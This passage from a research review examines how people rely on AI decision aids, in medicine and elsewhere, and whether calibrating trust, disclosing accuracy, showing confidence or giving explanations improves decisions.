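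Experts made that mistake outside medicine, in a study that measured both errors. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded the answers of 23 experienced quiz players before and after they saw suggestions from two AI team-mates. Teams failed to take up a correct suggestion in 3.9% of opportunities and gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7%. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the rate at which teams failed to take up the other's correct suggestion rose to 64.5%, and strong teams were especially prone to this. A doctor whose first impression is wrong could likewise find support for it in one source and dismiss another that is right.

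On the weighing account, people with stronger evidence of their own should give an aid less weight, so lower reliance among experts is not in itself a mistake. Whether an experienced doctor under-uses an AI depends on how accurate that doctor is without it.

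## Does correcting trust correct reliance?

Designers who believe that trust guides reliance can try to correct both over-reliance and under-use by bringing people's trust into line with what an aid can do. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, consider trust more critical than ever now that AI works alongside people as an assistant or colleague. To test whether this remedy works, researchers need to measure whether people's trust changed, what they then did with the aid's advice, and whether their decisions improved, but they seldom measure all three. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review, found only five studies that recorded clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together.

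### Why the right average is not enough

Suppose an aid diagnoses 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and is right in 80 of them. The table shows four users who all correctly believe the aid is right 80% of the time.

| What the user does | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Follows all the advice** | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| **Follows a random 80 pieces of advice** | 64 | 16 | 68 |
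| **Follows 80 pieces, chosen with some skill** | 72 | 8 | 84 |
| **Follows only the right advice** | 80 | 0 | 100 |

All four have perfectly calibrated trust, but they make between 68 and 100 correct decisions. They differ in how well they can tell which fifth of the advice is wrong, and knowing the aid's average accuracy does not help with that.

Asking people whether their trust is calibrated does not help either. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea. Those who thought their trust matched their system's performance also said they relied on the system more. But Rehman did not measure how well the systems performed, and acknowledges that the answers cannot show whether anyone's trust or reliance was appropriate. All four users in the table could truthfully say their trust was well calibrated.

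### Measuring appropriate reliance case by case

Researchers usually call reliance appropriate when people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. To measure this, many of them now record a person's answer before and after the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, found that ten used an approach that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. It has two rates:

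relative AI reliance = wrong answers that the user corrects by following right advice ÷ all cases in which the user is wrong at first and the advice is right

relative self-reliance = right answers that the user keeps despite wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the user is right at first and the advice is wrong

A doctor who accepts 15 of 20 useful corrections from the aid and resists 4 of 10 harmful ones scores 75% and 40%. The rates exclude cases in which the doctor and the aid agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whom the doctor would have believed if they had disagreed.

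Both rates judge a decision by how it turned out, so they penalise a doctor who sensibly follows a good aid on the occasions when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the user adopts the aid's answer, and calculate four scores:

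- R₀ is the score from always siding with the aid or always with the user's first answer, whichever is better overall.
- R is the best possible score, from siding with the aid only when the information favours it.
- Rₘ is the best possible score for someone who sides with the aid as often as this user does.
- B is the user's actual score.

They then divide the user's shortfall into two losses:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

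discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the aid too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

For example, suppose a guard and an AI disagree about 100 camera images. The AI is right about 45 of the 50 daylight images and 15 of the 50 night images, and the guard is right about the rest. Always siding with the AI gives 60 correct answers (R₀). Siding with the AI by day and the guard by night gives 80 (R).

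| Guard | Follows AI by day | Follows AI by night | Correct | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignores the AI** | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 40 | 2.0 | 0 |
| **Follows it half the time, at random** | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Follows it mostly by day** | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 66 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

More trust could help the guard who ignores the AI. It would not solve the problem of the guard who follows it at random, who already follows it exactly as often as an ideal guard would. (A total loss above 1 means that the guard does worse than R₀.)

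Guo and colleagues applied these measures to an online experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered logic questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not improved performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their shortfall in performance was discrimination loss, so correcting their overall trust would hardly have helped.

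The main calculation overstates what a person could achieve because it assumes the ideal decision-maker knows which answer was better on each question, but Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a more cautious estimate.

### Telling users how reliable the aid is

The most direct way to correct trust is to tell people how often the aid is right, so they don't have to infer it from a few memorable errors. In 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this with a simulated rifle-mounted system that, like the Patriot's IFF, sends a query for friendly forces to answer. When participants knew how reliable the system was, they adjusted their criterion to its reliability more appropriately.

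Knocton and colleagues also measured trust and sensitivity, using sonar images that contained a mine half the time. The aid was right about 83% of the images, but gave false alarms on 12% of the mine-free images in one setting and 24% in the other. Participants who knew the false-alarm rate trusted the aid more than those who did not. Their criterion for reporting a mine stayed about the same in both settings (1.12 and 1.09), whereas uninformed participants became readier to report mines when the aid gave more false alarms (their criterion fell from 1.12 to 1.01).

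The informed participants' steady criterion was sensible, because the aid was equally accurate in both settings, but it was not well adjusted. A criterion above 1 is very strict when half the images contain a mine, so these participants were consistently reluctant to report mines. Disclosure raised trust in the aid but did not improve sensitivity. The aid was not helping, since participants across both groups judged 81% to 82% of the images correctly with it and 84% in a later block without it.

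Showing people the AI's accuracy seems to have helped more in an experiment by Lai and Tan, which Guo and colleagues also reanalysed. People tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and those who saw the AI's accuracy beside its verdict performed best and accepted its verdicts most often. They would have done even better by accepting every verdict, because the AI was much better at the task than they were. In such a task, anything that makes people accept more advice tends to improve their accuracy, whether or not they can tell good advice from bad. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* warns that researchers often conflate the amount of reliance with the quality of decisions. But greater acceptance may not fully explain the improvement here. Compared with heatmaps that explained the verdict, showing the AI's accuracy reduced discrimination loss, while reliance loss stayed similar. This is surprising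 because the same accuracy figure applied to every review.

People can also know that an aid is good and still use it too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to work out the missing panel in visual patterns. They earned more for correct answers and knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They answered 37.0% correctly on their own and only 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer.

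Their self-confidence may explain this better than distrust does. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants rated their confidence at 3.66 out of 5, although most of their answers were wrong. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Telling people how accurate the AI is corrects only the trust side of Lee and Moray's comparison between trust and self-confidence.

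### Showing the aid's confidence in each case

A confidence figure for each case can show users which advice to doubt, if the figure is accurate. Suppose the 80% accurate aid is 90% confident in 60 cases and gets 54 of them right, and is 65% confident in the other 40 and gets 26 right. A user who would be right 75% of the time alone could follow the aid in the 60 cases and their own judgement in the 40. They would make 84 correct decisions (54 + 30), 4 more than by always following the aid, without trusting it any more or less on average.

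Gor and colleagues point out that AI systems are often confident and wrong. People may also make little use of confidence figures that are accurate. Students in Spain and Bliss's 2009 experiment followed an aid more often when it was confident, but the quiz players in Gor and colleagues' more recent study did not change their answers much more readily when the AI was more confident.

In a second experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 100 people each tried ten hard puzzles, of which the AI answered six correctly. People without the AI got 24.6% right. Those who saw the AI's probability for every possible answer got 60.5% right, and copying the AI would have given 60%. The other groups with AI scored slightly lower, but the differences among the groups with AI were not significant.

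The probabilities contained information that participants had not used. Cohen and colleagues went back to the same responses and accepted the AI's answer when its top option was much more probable than the next, and otherwise kept the participant's. This simple rule raised accuracy to 69.5%. They applied it after the experiment, so it might do less well on new puzzles, but the result suggests that software could sometimes make better use of an AI's confidence than the person who sees it.

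Explaining why an AI is uncertain may add little to reporting how certain it is. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people checking facts were more confident in their own decisions when the AI reported high certainty. An explanation of its uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI. Gor and colleagues cite earlier medical research in which doctors diagnosed more accurately with confidence scores than without them.

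### Explaining the aid's reasoning

An explanation could expose a wrong answer by revealing a mistake in the reasoning behind it. It could also reassure people without helping them check anything. When Dzindolet's group explained to students why an aid might err, the students trusted it more, even when it did not deserve that trust. An explanation's effect depends largely on whether people can check it.

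Cohen and colleagues' third experiment used verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. Eighty people in four groups saw answers from ChatGPT-5, which were right 60% of the time.

| What people saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| **Answer and probabilities** | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
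| **Answer and an expert's explanation** | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| **Answer and the AI's explanation** | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations helped people both accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones, and only the group given explanations did better than the AI alone. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups that rated it. With 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the large gain in accuracy did not require a large change in trust.

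The AI's explanations did not have this benefit for the visual puzzles. In the experiment with 27 people, adding an explanation to the AI's answer raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, while accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. A reader can test each step of a verbal argument, but checking a fluent description of a visual pattern may be as hard as solving the puzzle.

#### Explanations for doctors

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 medical imaging cases without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Those who saw a ranked list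 of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, were not clearly more accurate than those without help.

Part of the benefit may have come from better advice rather than better use of it. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the AI was right. It had no significant advantage among cases in which all formats were right or all were wrong, though this comparison excludes the cases in which the formats differed most.

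Step-by-step reasoning did not make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting bad advice. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they gave the AI's diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with the reasoning, 30.6% with the plain output, and 80.0% with the ranked list. The list of alternatives evidently did not protect these radiologists from a wrong first choice, even though doctors learn to consider several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early.

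Explanations also failed in Jabbour and colleagues' randomised study of deliberately biased AI, which involved clinicians in 13 US states, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with an ordinary AI and explanations, as Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports. It fell by 11.3 points with a biased AI, and explanations did not reduce the harm. The explanations clearly showed that the AI was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians had the evidence against the advice on screen, as did the AutoCAMS students who opened every reading and still accepted a wrong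 diagnosis.

Where AI does help doctors, explanations may add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a map of the image regions that influenced the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, a further gain too small to distinguish from chance. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants saw either the AI's overall performance figures or one of two kinds of explanation. All three groups detected 60% to 62% of infections, so the explanations helped no more than the performance figures did.

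*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports that clinicians felt significantly more confident in their diagnoses with an AI whose predictions they could inspect, but their accuracy did not significantly improve.

Some studies had better results. Strong and colleagues found 11 that reported a good match between clinicians' trust and the AI's competence, some with higher diagnostic accuracy. In one of them, explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. The content of an explanation seems to matter. In Gor and colleagues' quiz, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. People could compare these explanations directly with the question. A map of influential regions, by contrast, shows where the AI found its evidence but not whether it interpreted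 that evidence correctly.

### Asking for an answer first

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the aid's. They then have to examine the evidence themselves, and the aid's answer cannot influence their first impression. This changes how people reach a decision without necessarily changing how much they trust the aid.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists "cognitive forcing", a family of designs that make people think before they accept advice, among the remedies with positive results. It lists displays of uncertainty and most kinds of explanation as having no effect. However, 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed tested novices, and only a few studies tested each remedy.

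Fogliato and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which participants read profiles of criminal defendants and predicted who would be re-arrested. One group saw the AI's prediction along with the profile, while the other made a prediction first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. The groups did not clearly differ in accuracy, false positive rate or false negative rate. Guo and colleagues question whether the groups were this similar, because the best performance a rational decision-maker could have achieved differed between them.

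Committing to an answer first could also do harm if people become attached to a wrong one. The initially confident puzzle-solvers rarely deferred to the AI, although most of their first answers were wrong. An independent first reading may well be worth protecting for an experienced radiologist, but it may only give a novice who is right far less often than the aid another reason to reject good advice.

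This also affects how to interpret research on the other remedies. Researchers can calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance only if people answer once before seeing the AI's advice, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review asked them to do so. Those studies' results may not apply to a hospital where doctors see the AI's diagnosis as soon as they open the case.

### Asking doctors to judge the AI

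Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried to calibrate physicians' trust case by case. Twenty physicians in Japan read 20 medical histories, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and had three minutes to suggest up to three of their own. The AI's list contained the correct diagnosis in half the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for each case, whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list.

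These ten were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a gain of about 4 percentage points to a loss of about 13. The prompt is therefore unlikely to have helped much, at least among physicians like these.

The prompt did not calibrate the physicians' trust, so this result does not show that calibrated trust is useless. The physicians judged the list correctly 61.5% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They thought the list contained the diagnosis in 87 of the 100 judgements where it did and in 64 of the 100 where it did not. At the end, they estimated the AI's accuracy at about 72.5%, while physicians without the prompt estimated 45%, and the true figure was 50%. The difference between the two groups' estimates was not significant either. The prompt instructed physicians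 to assess the AI, but they received no new evidence for doing so and no feedback on their mistakes. By contrast, trainees who see an aid fail during practice at least learn what a failure looks like.

Physicians made the right diagnosis in 54.5% of cases when they judged the list correctly and in 20.8% when they misjudged it. This relationship remained after Sakamoto and colleagues allowed for how common the disease was and how typical its symptoms were. But good diagnosis may produce well-calibrated trust, rather than the reverse, because a physician who has worked out the diagnosis can look for it in the list.

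### Is trust the wrong target?

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that designers should stop treating calibrated trust as a general goal. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the tool about which path was shorter, but that was not the most important question.

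Benk and Sokol argue that calibration requires a known right answer, a stable standard and a fixed set of options. Decision theorists call such problems "small worlds". In a "large world", people may not know what could happen, which options they have or even what they want, and talking to an AI may change their goals. Following advice is also just one way to deal with uncertainty. A hiker in fog could wait for it to clear, turn back or ask someone more experienced. Benk and Sokol want AI to help people work out what they are deciding and how to decide it, instead of giving them a recommendation to accept or reject.

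The case of Adam Hart, the nurse who refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient after a sepsis alert, supports part of this argument. Even if his trust in the alert had been perfectly calibrated, he would still have had to decide how to treat her.

But a diagnostic aid usually answers a narrower question than the one the hiker faced. A woman either has breast cancer or does not, even if the best treatment depends on what she values. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems and object only to using it for other problems. People also need some idea of how good an aid is to choose among the alternatives Benk and Sokol describe. A hiker deciding whether to consult the tool or a more experienced companion must judge how good each one's advice is likely to be.

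Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good decision. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) want experiments to rest on a well-specified decision problem. In *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), Hullman explains that researchers need to meet certain conditions before they can blame people's losses on bias. Benk and Sokol reply that this standard excludes the open-ended decisions they consider most important. They may be right, but they also admit that it is hard to judge a decision by its process instead of its outcome. Unless researchers agree on a standard for open-ended decisions, they will struggle to show that an AI that helps people explore their uncertainty leads to better decisions and not just more confident ones.

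Even for well-defined problems, the experiments give designers a reason not to focus mainly on changing trust. Knocton and colleagues raised trust without improving detection, while Cohen and colleagues greatly improved accuracy on logic questions without a detectable change in trust. A designer who measured only trust would have wrongly preferred the first intervention.

Average trust matters more when people have to decide in advance whether to check an aid at all. Lucas and colleagues note that many people trusted ChatGPT's output before learning that it could invent references. Someone who knows this can look up every reference without guessing which ones are false.
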